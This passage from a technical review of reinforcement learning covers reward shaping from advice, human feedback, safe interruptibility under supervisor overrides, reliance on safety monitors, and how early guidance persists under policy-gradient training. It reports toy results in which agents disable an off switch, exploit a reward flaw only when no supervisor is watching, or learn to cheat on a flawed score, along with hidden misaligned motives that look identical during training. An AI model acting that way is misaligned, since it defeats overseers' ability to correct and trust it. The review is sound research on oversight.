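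Behboudian and colleagues repeated the 20 by 20 grid and pole-balancing tests with good advice and confirmed that the original method speeds up learning. They tested bad advice only in a two-by-two grid, where the adviser gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal and the task gave a reward of 1 for reaching it. The agents never settled on the best policy, even when they initially explored on half their steps. In a square next to the goal, stepping away brings a reward of 1 from the adviser and lets the agent collect more later, while stepping into the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, found the same weakness in pole balancing, where agents using dynamic potential-based advice with a penalty for reducing the pole's tilt performed poorly throughout 1.2 million training steps.

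Neither group switched off the bad advice and continued training. In the small grid, an agent that stores its values in a table should recover quickly, provided it has already learned the value of stepping into the goal. The advice has inflated the values of the moves the agent keeps making, and each repetition without the adviser's reward lowers them. The forgetful robot's problem was harder to undo because the shaping had lowered the value of a corridor the robot no longer used, and only exploration could correct that value.

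The repair for dynamic potential-based advice is to add the current $\Phi_t(s,a)$ to each action's stored value when the agent chooses an action. Behboudian and colleagues proved that this restores the guarantee, and their agents found the best policy despite the bad adviser. But good advice then slowed learning in the small grid and gave no benefit in the two larger tasks. This happens because the agent initially ranks an action lower after the adviser praises it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and advice of 1, the first advised step lowers the action's potential from 0 to −0.1. The shaping reward for that step uses the old potential, which was zero, so the stored value doesn't change. When the agent next compares actions, it adds −0.1 to that value and ranks the action below ones it has never tried.

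### Applying advice only to the choice of action

Behboudian and colleagues then left the reward alone. Under their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns $Q$ from the task reward and separately learns $\Phi$ from the negated advice, as before. When it is not exploring, it takes the action that maximises

$$Q_t(s,a) - \xi_t\,\Phi_t(s,a).$$

Since $\Phi$ learns from the negative of the advice, $-\Phi$ estimates how much approval an action will bring in the long run. The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and decreases by $1/C$ after each episode, so it reaches zero after $C$ episodes.

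Once the advice weight reaches zero, the agent acts on $Q$ alone, and convergence depends on the ordinary conditions for the learning method. For tabular Sarsa, these are the same as for Q-learning, except that exploration must also fade slowly towards zero. Because Sarsa is on-policy, its values still reflect the detours that the advice caused, and the agent needs further experience to correct them. If a designer stops exploration before the advice weight reaches zero, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

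In the small grid, PIES found the best policy with either the good or the bad adviser. With good advice it learned somewhat faster than plain Sarsa there, and clearly faster in the 20 by 20 grid and in pole balancing. But Behboudian and colleagues chose $C$ separately for each case. In the small grid they set $C$ to 50 episodes for the good adviser and 5 for the bad one, which requires knowing in advance which adviser is good.

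Suppose the robot has already learned the true values of both corridors, and an adviser wrongly gives left an approval of 1. The robot will go right only when $\xi$ falls below 0.154, the difference between the two values. It takes the wrong corridor on 43 trips with $C = 50$ and on five with $C = 5$. The bias is temporary in both cases, but the schedule determines how long it lasts, regardless of how much evidence the robot has against the advice.

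*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The agent follows either $Q$ or the adviser for the whole episode and compares the results. Favouring whichever has the higher return so far can keep the agent following mediocre advice, because the adviser is useful from the first episode, while the agent's own policy has barely begun to improve. In the paper's 20 by 20 grid, the real goal gave a reward of 100, and a "friendly" adviser directed the agent to a nearer corner that gave 5 and ended the episode. An agent that mostly chose whichever had the higher return so far kept following the adviser.

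They address this by estimating how good each option could become. They assume that an option's results only improve with use, fit a rising curve to its past results, and extrapolate the curve over the remaining episodes. One version follows the option with the higher optimistic estimate, and it recovered the best policy in the friendly-adviser test almost as fast as an agent without advice. Another tries both options equally and permanently drops the adviser once its optimistic estimate falls below a pessimistic estimate for $Q$. The estimates also assume that using one option doesn't affect the results of the other, which is hard to accept here because they attribute the benefit of good advice to the experience it provides for learning $Q$.

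Hu and colleagues used a method that learns how much weight to give the advice instead of following a schedule. It adjusts a separate weight for each state and action to raise the task reward. In the test with harmful advice, the average weight turned negative, so the agents learned to use the advice in reverse. With continuous actions, two of the three variants balanced the pole for about 180 of 200 steps, close to the performance of an unguided agent.

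### What people mean by reward

All these methods treat advice as a fixed function that assigns a number to each action. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) studied how people reward a learner in practice. Its 39 participants trained virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering a garden. After each step, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

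The researchers added up the responses around a six-step loop that follows the path for a while and returns to the start through the garden. If the rewards had come from a potential function, the total without discounting would be zero. It averaged +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total. On average, one lap therefore earned more than the largest reward the scale allowed for entering the house, and a dog that maximised reward could keep repeating the loop. About half the people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. About as many also rewarded dogs for staying on the path while walking away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by pacing up and down. Only one person gave feedback that would have taught a reward-maximising dog the task.

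Most participants expected dogs to take later rewards into account, and 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. Praise means "that was the right thing to do", and people expect the learner to infer the task from it. The loop is harmless for such a learner, because the scoldings on the way back mark those steps as wrong. A reward-maximising learner accepts the scoldings to get more praise.

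People might correct their feedback once they saw the learner exploit it, so a second experiment had 37 people train one dog over eight days. The dog followed a script in which it improved for five days, behaved perfectly for two, and walked the loop on the last. The average total for the loop fell to +0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave it a positive total. Participants had also praised correct steps less as the dog improved, as if weaning it off praise. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments where people taught learning algorithms that responded to them, including some that maximised the feedback. People's strong tendency to use feedback to communicate persisted across the studies.

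Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021) that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a painful one if it conveys the same message. When people can speak freely, they seldom give commands such as "go right". In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs played a teaching game with unrestricted messages. Evaluations appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions of desirable features in 34%, and commands in only 6%, partly because a whole route was hard to describe in words.

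### Feedback as a judgement of one action

TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, fits this kind of feedback better. The agent learns to predict the trainer's response to each action and takes the action with the highest predicted response. It doesn't add up future responses, so it has no reason to walk a lap of the garden for the total reward. Ho and colleagues likewise observed that the two ways of reading feedback can lead to different behaviour only if the learner gives weight to later feedback.

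In its basic form, TAMER uses no task reward. After the trainer leaves, the agent keeps following its model of the trainer's approval and has no reward signal to correct any mistakes in that model. Knox and Stone later combined human feedback with task reward. In some versions, the predicted feedback only biases the choice of action, so a designer can gradually reduce its weight to zero.

Behboudian and colleagues argue that PIES is more general than TAMER because it takes the long-term consequences of advice into account. That is an advantage if the advice behaves like a reward. With feedback like that of Ho and colleagues' participants, PIES could bring back the loop, because it would count the praise from future laps as a reason to walk them. The agent would still reach the best policy eventually, but it might spend the early episodes, when the advice was supposed to help most, walking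 laps.

### The guarantees now available

Researchers have since found ways to make bonuses safe even when they lack the potential form. Bahrpeyma describes two, both developed for the bonuses that agents give themselves for exploring. Generalized reward matching subtracts every bonus before the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 is canceled two steps later by subtracting 0.5/0.81 = 0.62, which makes the discounted total zero. The other method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, uses the agent's estimates of task value and changes the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better than the best one. This method doesn't require episodes that end, but its proof assumes that training settles on a stable policy. The correction also depends on estimates that are least reliable early in training.

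Bahrpeyma warns against claiming that shaping preserves the best policy of the original task when the potential depends on the learner's values or current policy. A proof might still hold for a larger problem that includes the learner's internal state, but that is a different claim. Dynamic potential-based advice uses a potential that depends on the agent's current policy. Human feedback can create the same dependence, as with the people who gave less praise as their dog improved.

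Bahrpeyma's framework puts methods like PIES, which influence the choice of action and leave the reward unchanged, in a separate class. Theorems about reward shaping don't apply to these methods, so any guarantee has to come from the rule the agent uses to learn from actions that someone else has influenced.

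## What does an agent learn when a human overrides its actions?

A person supervising a learning robot sometimes takes over the controls, which changes only the action the robot executes, not the task reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it has more reason to stay inside and sort, and it may keep doing so after the person has left.

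Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that eventually act as if nobody will interrupt them again. They proved that Q-learning with a table of values produces such agents, as long as the agent keeps executing every action in every state. Ordinary Sarsa does not, because its update uses the next action taken, which may be the supervisor's.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa fails using an agent with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying put, or 1 per step on a route through a second state, where a supervisor forces it at least half the time to make a move that earns nothing. Staying put is worth 1.8 in discounted reward. The other route is worth 2 without the supervisor but at most 1.75 with one, so Sarsa learns to stay put. After the supervisor leaves, the agent earns a tenth less than it could. As with the robot and its two corridors, this bias fades only if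 the agent keeps exploring. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor then executes a different one.

### The agent's policy and the executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. The agent holds a policy $\pi$, which they call the virtual policy. A rule $P_A$ turns it into the behaviour that takes place, the empirical policy:

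$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

The rule can block some actions, replace them with random ones, or depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor simulates the agent before letting it act.

Suppose the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. Three of the methods Langlois and Everitt studied move $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V$. They differ only in $V$, the value they give to $s'$. A fourth method compares whole policies by their total reward.

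| Method | Value of the next state, $V$ | Policy it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | The best one for the task without overrides |
| Virtual Sarsa | $Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from the agent's own policy | The best one for the task without overrides |
| Empirical Sarsa | $Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ the next action executed | One that allows for future overrides but not for an override of the current action |
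| Whole-policy search | None | The one that earns most with the overrides in place |

For agents that store a separate value for each action in each state, Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policies listed in the table, again provided that the agent never stops executing every action in every state. For both versions of Sarsa, exploration must also fade. Empirical Sarsa converges only if a suitable policy exists, and sometimes none does. In their counterexample, the override applies only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. That action looks best until the agent is certain to choose it, and then it looks bad, so the agent can never settle on a policy. The table's entry for policy search describes its objective, but an actual search can get stuck on a worse policy.

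These results show that whether these methods end up ignoring overrides depends on whether the next action in the update comes from the agent or from the override. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave a common explanation, that Q-learning and Sarsa differ because Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy, although it noted that a simple modification can sometimes make on-policy methods safe. But Virtual Sarsa ends up ignoring overrides just as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy, since it learns from actions drawn from the agent's current policy.

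### Four learners and a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested the methods on a task that an agent can do either in simulation or for real. The agent chooses the setting, but one time in ten it gets the other one. Completing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either setting. When the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, which earns −3.

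Each method produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, which lasted ten million steps each. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor stopped them. From the rewards above, this policy earns −2.6 per episode on average. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, earning 0.6 on average. Policy search found the highest-earning policy, which behaves properly in simulation, exploits the flaw in the real task, and earns 2.7.

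The researchers didn't remove the supervisor, but we can calculate what each policy would earn if they did. The Q-learning policy would earn 2.8, the most any policy can earn without overrides, and the empirical Sarsa policy would earn 1.2. By this measure, Q-learning has no lasting bias. That also means it learned nothing about the flaw from the overrides, and would start exploiting the flaw as soon as the supervisor left.

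Two small grid tasks adapted from Leike and colleagues divided the algorithms in the same way. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent in a corridor unless it first takes a detour to disable the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but random moves then replace most of its actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and policy search disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the theory suggests. Individual runs in the off-switch task fluctuated between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

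Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, policy search and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favoured whichever options the agent's policy made unlikely. Q-learning always chose the best option and earned −0.46 on average. Policy search learned to favour the worst option and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better options and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the override nor adapted to it successfully. The guarantees for Q-learning are therefore little help in predicting how overrides affect the many robots and language models that learn by policy gradients.

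When several agents learn together, overrides can affect what even a Q-learning agent learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car reaches its destination faster if Adam doesn't brake, so it learns to follow too closely. It doesn't distinguish Adam's overrides from ordinary traffic. If the agents can detect interruptions, removing the affected steps from their training data solves the problem.

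### An action the supervisor never allows

All the updates in the table credit the action the agent executed. A programmer can instead credit the action the agent chose, treating the override as part of the environment. Suppose a car can take a bend fast or carefully. Going fast would cause a crash, with a reward of −10, and going carefully earns 1. During training, a supervisor replaces every "fast" with "careful".

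If the software credits the reward to the action the car chose, "fast" and "careful" both earn 1 every time. Both estimates approach 1, and the car may well be choosing "fast" when the supervisor leaves. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first crash lowers the estimate for "fast" to 1 + 0.1 × (−10 − 1) = −0.1, and the car switches to "careful". The bias is temporary, but the car has to crash to correct it.

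If the software credits the executed action, the estimate for "careful" still approaches 1, but the estimate for "fast" keeps its starting value because the car never goes fast. If that value is 0, the car learns to prefer "careful", though it will still crash when it explores without the supervisor. If both actions start at 5, the car chooses "fast" throughout training, and the supervisor overrides it each time. After the supervisor leaves, three crashes lower the estimate for "fast" from 5 to 3.5, 2.15 and then 0.94, which is below the estimate for "careful".

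Q-learning credits the executed action, so it can fail this way too. The proofs don't apply because they require the agent to execute every action repeatedly. Random exploration doesn't ensure this, since the supervisor also overrides "fast" when the car picks it at random. But in the simulation task, the agent's own exploration sometimes fooled the supervisor, and roughly one real attempt in fifteen went ahead.

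The guarantee therefore requires letting through some of the actions the supervisor is there to prevent. Orseau and Armstrong have the agent ignore the stop button with a probability that shrinks very slowly. In one of their schedules, this probability is proportional to $1/\log t$ at step $t$. If the constant is 1, the agent still ignores 14% of button presses after a thousand steps and 7% after a million. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such slow schedules are for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that schedules that shrink the probability faster may be enough in practice. But if the action "fast" means a crash, even a few ignored button presses may be too many.

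### Agents that come to need the override

The largest test of reliance used automatic overrides. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, many with a monitor that replaced unsafe actions, and tested them with the monitor on and off. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, docked in 92% of tests with the monitor on and 34% with it off.

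A small penalty for each override helped, but not reliably. In the same task, success fell from 73% to 46% when the monitor was turned off, while in a three-dimensional version it was about 90% with or without the monitor. In an easier task, balancing a pendulum, the agents succeeded every time, whether the monitor was on or off. Whether an agent became dependent on the monitor varied with the random seed. Crediting the executed action did not solve the problem, since agents trained this way in the two-dimensional task also did worse without the monitor, as the example of the bend would suggest.

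The agents that succeeded most consistently had trained without a monitor and been penalized for actual safety violations, so they had experienced what a monitor prevents. Dependence on the monitor was also less common with the study's off-policy method, but this is weak evidence because agents trained with that method had trouble learning to dock at all.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found much the same in a game between snakes. An agent trained without a shield (software that blocks risky moves) did better than every agent trained with one when they were tested over 1,000 games without a shield. Even a penalty of 100 for each blocked move didn't close the gap. This may be because the shield penalizes moves that could lead to trouble later, which makes the connection to the collision itself harder to learn.

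One remedy is to withdraw the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying it with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent starts to experience the consequences of forbidden actions. This suits tasks where a mistake would not be disastrous; in other tasks, designers can keep the override. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same safety filter in training and deployment because the policy learns to cooperate with it. Relying on the filter then does no harm unless it fails or somebody removes it.

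### After a human supervisor leaves

Researchers now commonly remove the supervisor when they test agents that learn from takeovers. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), after every 200 training steps, a simulated car drove alone for 100 episodes on roads it hadn't trained on. Its supervisor during training was an automatic expert that itself reached the destination only about 80% of the time. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), which used human supervisors, also tested its agents running alone.

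Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a driving agent in simulation and on a real vehicle without any task reward. When a human takes over, their method labels the human's action +1 and the agent's rejected action −1, then spreads these values to other situations. If the human slows the car before a bend, the agent can learn to give driving fast there a low value without having to crash. During training, the agent's policy moves towards the human's and takeovers become rarer. But the values reflect the supervisor's judgement, and if that judgement was wrong, there is no task reward to correct them after the supervisor leaves.

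In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks. People tended to take over when progress stalled, and 30% of their takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The robots learned from both the takeovers and their own experience, using an off-policy method. By the end of training, they preferred different actions from those their supervisors had taken in the same situations, and the researchers estimated that the robots' choices were at least as good. The researchers attribute the difference to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The takeovers evidently hadn't fixed the supervisors' habits in the robots, but the study had no unguided control, so the takeovers may have had subtler effects.

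*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) deals with unreliable help by keeping the robot's actions close to the human's only where people act consistently. The robots reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading earlier method needed, and reached 100% on some long tasks.

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give a bonus for the actions a human takes. With an ordinary value estimate, the bonus spreads backwards to the situations that led to the takeover, so the robot learns to value getting stuck. In a simple grid, an agent trained this way failed to reach its goal. Their method therefore keeps a second estimate based only on the task reward and uses it for the value of the next state. On a two-armed robot, the resulting policy put a bottle into a backpack pocket in 15 of 30 tests, while the best competing method never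 succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten tests, compared with three.

They argue that the bonus leaves no long-term bias, because takeovers become rarer as the robot improves and make up a shrinking share of its training data. That argument doesn't cover the method's imitation term, which trains the robot to copy the human's corrections and keeps a weight of about 0.1. Even after the last takeover, further training with this term would keep pulling the robot towards what its supervisor did, including the mistakes.

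## Why can early guidance persist when the task reward is correct?

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Real agents usually explore less as training goes on, and some stop altogether, which is how the robot with two corridors could keep its habit of turning left. Guidance affects policy-gradient agents, which include many language models, more directly. They learn from actions sampled from their own policy, so guidance that makes an action more likely also gives the agent more experience of that action and less of the others.

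### Two actions with the same reward

Take an agent that makes a single choice among a few actions. It stores a number $\theta_i$ for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

If action $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the average reward is $J = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. Policy-gradient training changes each logit in proportion to its effect on $J$. When $\theta_i$ rises slightly, $\pi_i$ rises at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and the probability of every other action $j$ falls at the rate $\pi_i\pi_j$. Therefore

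$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_i \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

An action gains if it earns more than the average, and it gains faster if the agent already takes it often.

Now suppose that actions 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, $r^*$, and some other action earns less. The ratio $\pi_1/\pi_2$ equals $e^{\theta_1-\theta_2}$, and with very small steps the difference between the two logits changes at the rate

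$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(r^* - J).$$

The second factor is always positive, because softmax never reduces the probability of the worse action to exactly zero. If action 1 starts out more likely, the first factor is positive too, so action 1 extends its lead, which keeps the first factor positive. The ratio therefore rises throughout training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) appears to give the first proof of this result.

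For example, let the probabilities of three actions be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and their rewards 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.4, so a step of size 1 changes the logits by 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24. The first action's logit gains 0.12 on the second's, and the ratio of their probabilities rises from 3 to $3e^{0.12} \approx 3.38$. After 100 such steps the ratio is about 32. Its growth then slows because the agent rarely fails and $r^* - J$ is close to zero. A further tenfold rise takes roughly a hundred times as much training.

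Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the less likely of the two best actions eventually falls to zero probability. With very small steps, it does. The logit updates add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. The logits of the worse actions fall without limit, so the logit of at least one best action must rise without limit. For the two best actions, $e^{-\theta_2} - e^{-\theta_1}$ also stays constant. If the second action is less likely, this value is positive, so $\theta_2$ cannot rise without limit. Only $\theta_1$ can, so the second action's probability shrinks to zero.

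If guidance gave the first action its head start, the bias is strictly permanent, and further training on the task reward strengthens it. The reward and the agent's estimates are correct. Both actions are worth exactly 1, and either one completes the task perfectly, so the task reward leaves the choice between them open and the guidance settles it.

Whether the head start grows, persists or disappears depends on how the policy is trained. The natural gradient rescales each update according to its effect on the probabilities. Barzdukas and colleagues note that this keeps the ratio between equally rewarded actions fixed, so the head start persists without growing. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomness. The policy that maximises the reward plus this bonus gives equally rewarded actions equal probabilities, so training towards it removes the head start. A penalty for departing from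 the starting policy instead preserves the starting ratio. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) describes a theoretical setting where reinforcement learning ends with a balanced distribution over the possible answers, so the winner-takes-all result is not a general law of reinforcement learning.

### A better action that starts out unlikely

A head start can also help an action that earns less. Suppose three actions earn rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0, and the agent takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average reward is 0.5, so the first action's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the second's by only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The second action has the larger advantage over the average, but its logit rises less because the agent takes it a fifth as often as the first.

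With steps of size 1, the worse action's lead grows from 5:1 to nearly 9:1 over the first 15 steps. By step 30, the agent still takes the worse action about 85% of the time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the worse action has almost no advantage left, while the better action still has one. The better action overtakes it after about 65 steps. The bias is temporary, but stopping training at step 30 would leave an agent that strongly prefers the wrong action.

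*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that exact softmax updates always reach the best action eventually. After $t$ steps, the reward falls short of the best possible by at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability of the best action at any point in training. The guarantee is weak if guidance has made $c$ small, since a tenfold drop in $c$ makes the bound a hundred times larger. In one of the paper's examples, the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts with a 94% probability of the worst action. If the remaining probability is 5% for the best action and 1% for the second best, the agent is close to the best policy after about 100 steps, but if those two percentages are swapped, it needs more than 7,000.

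An early preference takes even longer to overcome when the rewards differ only slightly. If an agent chooses between two actions that earn 0.99 and 1, and starts with a 90% preference for the worse one, the better one catches up after about 660 steps of size 1. From 99% it takes about 5,400 steps, and from 99.9% about 51,000. Exact ties may be rare in real tasks, but when rewards are nearly tied, the effect of strong early guidance can outlast any realistic training run. In the experiments of *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), agents that chose among three actions and started nearly certain of one learned nothing, even when they used the exact gradient.

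### What small samples add

Real agents have to estimate the gradient from the actions they try. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, draws several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A response that isn't drawn gets no credit.

In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published toy models of these dynamics, using a close relative of GRPO. The agents started with equal probabilities of taking two equally rewarded actions. The exact gradient would have kept those probabilities equal, but individual runs drifted towards one action or the other, depending on which the agent happened to try early. The runs varied less with larger sample groups and a lower learning rate. As with the two corridors, an unguided control can therefore develop a strong preference.

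In Geodesic's other example, an honest attempt at the task earns 0.8 on average because it succeeds 80% of the time, exploiting a flaw in the scoring always earns 1, and an ineffective attempt earns 0. If the agent starts out equally likely to work honestly or cheat, following the exact gradient leads it to cheat. If cheating starts out unlikely enough, the agent learns honest work first, but still learns to cheat with enough further training. With small samples, some runs from these apparently safe starting points try cheating early and learn it straight away. Early guidance towards honesty can therefore delay cheating in this example, but it doesn't correct the reward.

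Sampling can even make a bias against a better action permanent. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proved that the sampled softmax gradient converges in probability to the best action, but the sampled natural gradient can settle on any action. When the agent takes an action, the natural-gradient update changes that action's logit by the step size times the reward, divided by the action's probability. If all rewards are positive, any action the agent tries becomes more likely, even if another would have been better.

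Suppose the two actions have rewards of 0.8 and 1, the step size is 1, and the agent starts with equal probabilities. If it takes the worse action first, the probability of that action rises from 50% to 83%. Taking it again raises the probability to 93%. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives a 36% chance that the agent never takes the better action. If earlier guidance has raised the worse action's starting probability to 90%, the chance of never taking the better action is 83%, even though the reward correctly ranks that action higher.

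This update is cruder than most in use because it doesn't subtract the average reward. With GRPO, which does, a group of responses that all earn the same reward causes no change. But Mei and colleagues also proved a more general trade-off for their setting, which has one state and noiseless rewards. A method that learns only from its own choices can be certain to reach the best action, but then its shortfall shrinks no faster than in proportion to $1/t$. Any faster method of this kind has some chance of never reaching the best action. As a remedy, *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proposes drawing actions from a separate policy that gives each one a high enough probability. The Q-learning theorem requires the same continued exploration.

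### Two motives with the same reward

The actions discussed so far have been visibly different, but Geodesic also applied the model to motives that can't be told apart during training. Its agent's behaviour is a mixture of three patterns of thought, and training adjusts the weight of each. An ineffective pattern usually fails at the task, and an aligned one usually completes it. A misaligned pattern does exactly as well as the aligned one in training but usually fails elsewhere.

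The task reward depends only on actions, so the aligned and misaligned patterns earn the same average reward. Mathematically, they are like two tied actions, and whichever starts with more weight pulls ahead. Geodesic ran the model from three different starting mixtures. Success rates rose identically in all three runs, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern produced an agent that behaved well outside training. If guidance had set the starting mixture, its effect would not have been visible in the agent's behavior during training.

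Geodesic cautioned that the models "definitely aren't proof that we'll see these same effects in LLMs". The models cover one task and three actions, and the results rely on the softmax form. The motives may also not earn exactly equal reward. An agent with a hidden aim might occasionally act on it during training and lose reward. The honest motive could then win even if it starts out rare, though by the near-tie calculation above, this could take a long time.

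Barzdukas and colleagues built language models in which the mixture is known. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small Gemma model to answer science questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt has the label A and refuses when it has the label B, and "Bob" does the opposite. After this training, the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on label A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were the same. Training on label B instead produced the same pattern with the characters and labels reversed.

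The result also held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In another version, the characters had no names and differed in the language they reasoned in. Although no reward ever depended on the language, reinforcement learning on one label raised the share of answers with Chinese reasoning on that label from 42% to 97%. On the other label, where the model had learned to refuse after reasoning in Chinese, accuracy fell from 55% to 11%.

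These experiments confirm that reinforcement learning can choose between patterns of behaviour a model has already learned and carry the chosen one into situations it never trained on. They don't test the effect of a head start, because Alice and Bob earned very different rewards. A third experiment comes closer. The model first learned three characters, which answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions from 2025, which the last two characters answer equally well. The 2025 character ended up with 81% of the responses. If its 3 to 1 lead over the 2026 character had persisted unchanged, it could have had at most 75%. The direction of the difference is consistent with the theory, but the difference is small and could be due to sampling chance.

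When the researchers moved on to questions from 2026, which only one character answers, that character rose to 96%. Its rival lost its earlier advantage as soon as the reward distinguished between them. A bias that is permanent under one task reward can thus disappear under a slightly broader one. The model still scored zero on questions from 2027, because all the characters refused them.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from a less artificial setting. They pretrained small language models on several collections of solved maths problems, each with its own format, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The models quickly settled on one format. They even moved towards a single style of quotation mark, although the style had no effect on the reward. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy preserved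 some of the minority formats.

The starting proportions alone didn't decide the outcome. One model began with 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, and it switched to the rarer format, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the pretraining data in the more common format, the model started with similar proportions but settled on that less accurate format and finished with a lower score. In most of their runs, the model settled on the most accurate format. The softmax model predicts this when differences in reward are large, but it can't explain why these two models settled on different formats when they started with similar proportions and the same format was more accurate for both. Real networks share parameters among all their responses, so training on one response also changes others.

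### Networks that learn too much from early experience

In all these cases, the agent lacks the experience that would correct it. Neural networks can also lose the ability to learn from good experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this problem after the human tendency to give first impressions too much weight.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot was trained to run using a method that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Normally, the network is updated once for each new step. In the "heavy priming" condition, it was updated 100,000 times on just 100 collected steps before normal training resumed. After almost a million new steps, the robot still hadn't recovered.

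Nikishin and colleagues tested whether an agent that runs badly might fail to improve because it gathers only bad data. They took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same settings and a fresh network. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the experience was good enough and the old network could not use it. The robot with two corridors, by contrast, lacked the data it needed, and would have recovered if someone had given it a record of trips through both.

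The remedy was to erase part or all of the network at regular intervals and keep the stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. On a standard set of Atari games, resetting the last layer every 20,000 steps raised the typical score from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated robots, periodic resets raised the scores of two methods from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Resets made little difference on a task where the agents already had no trouble. Erasing the stored experience as well was very harmful.

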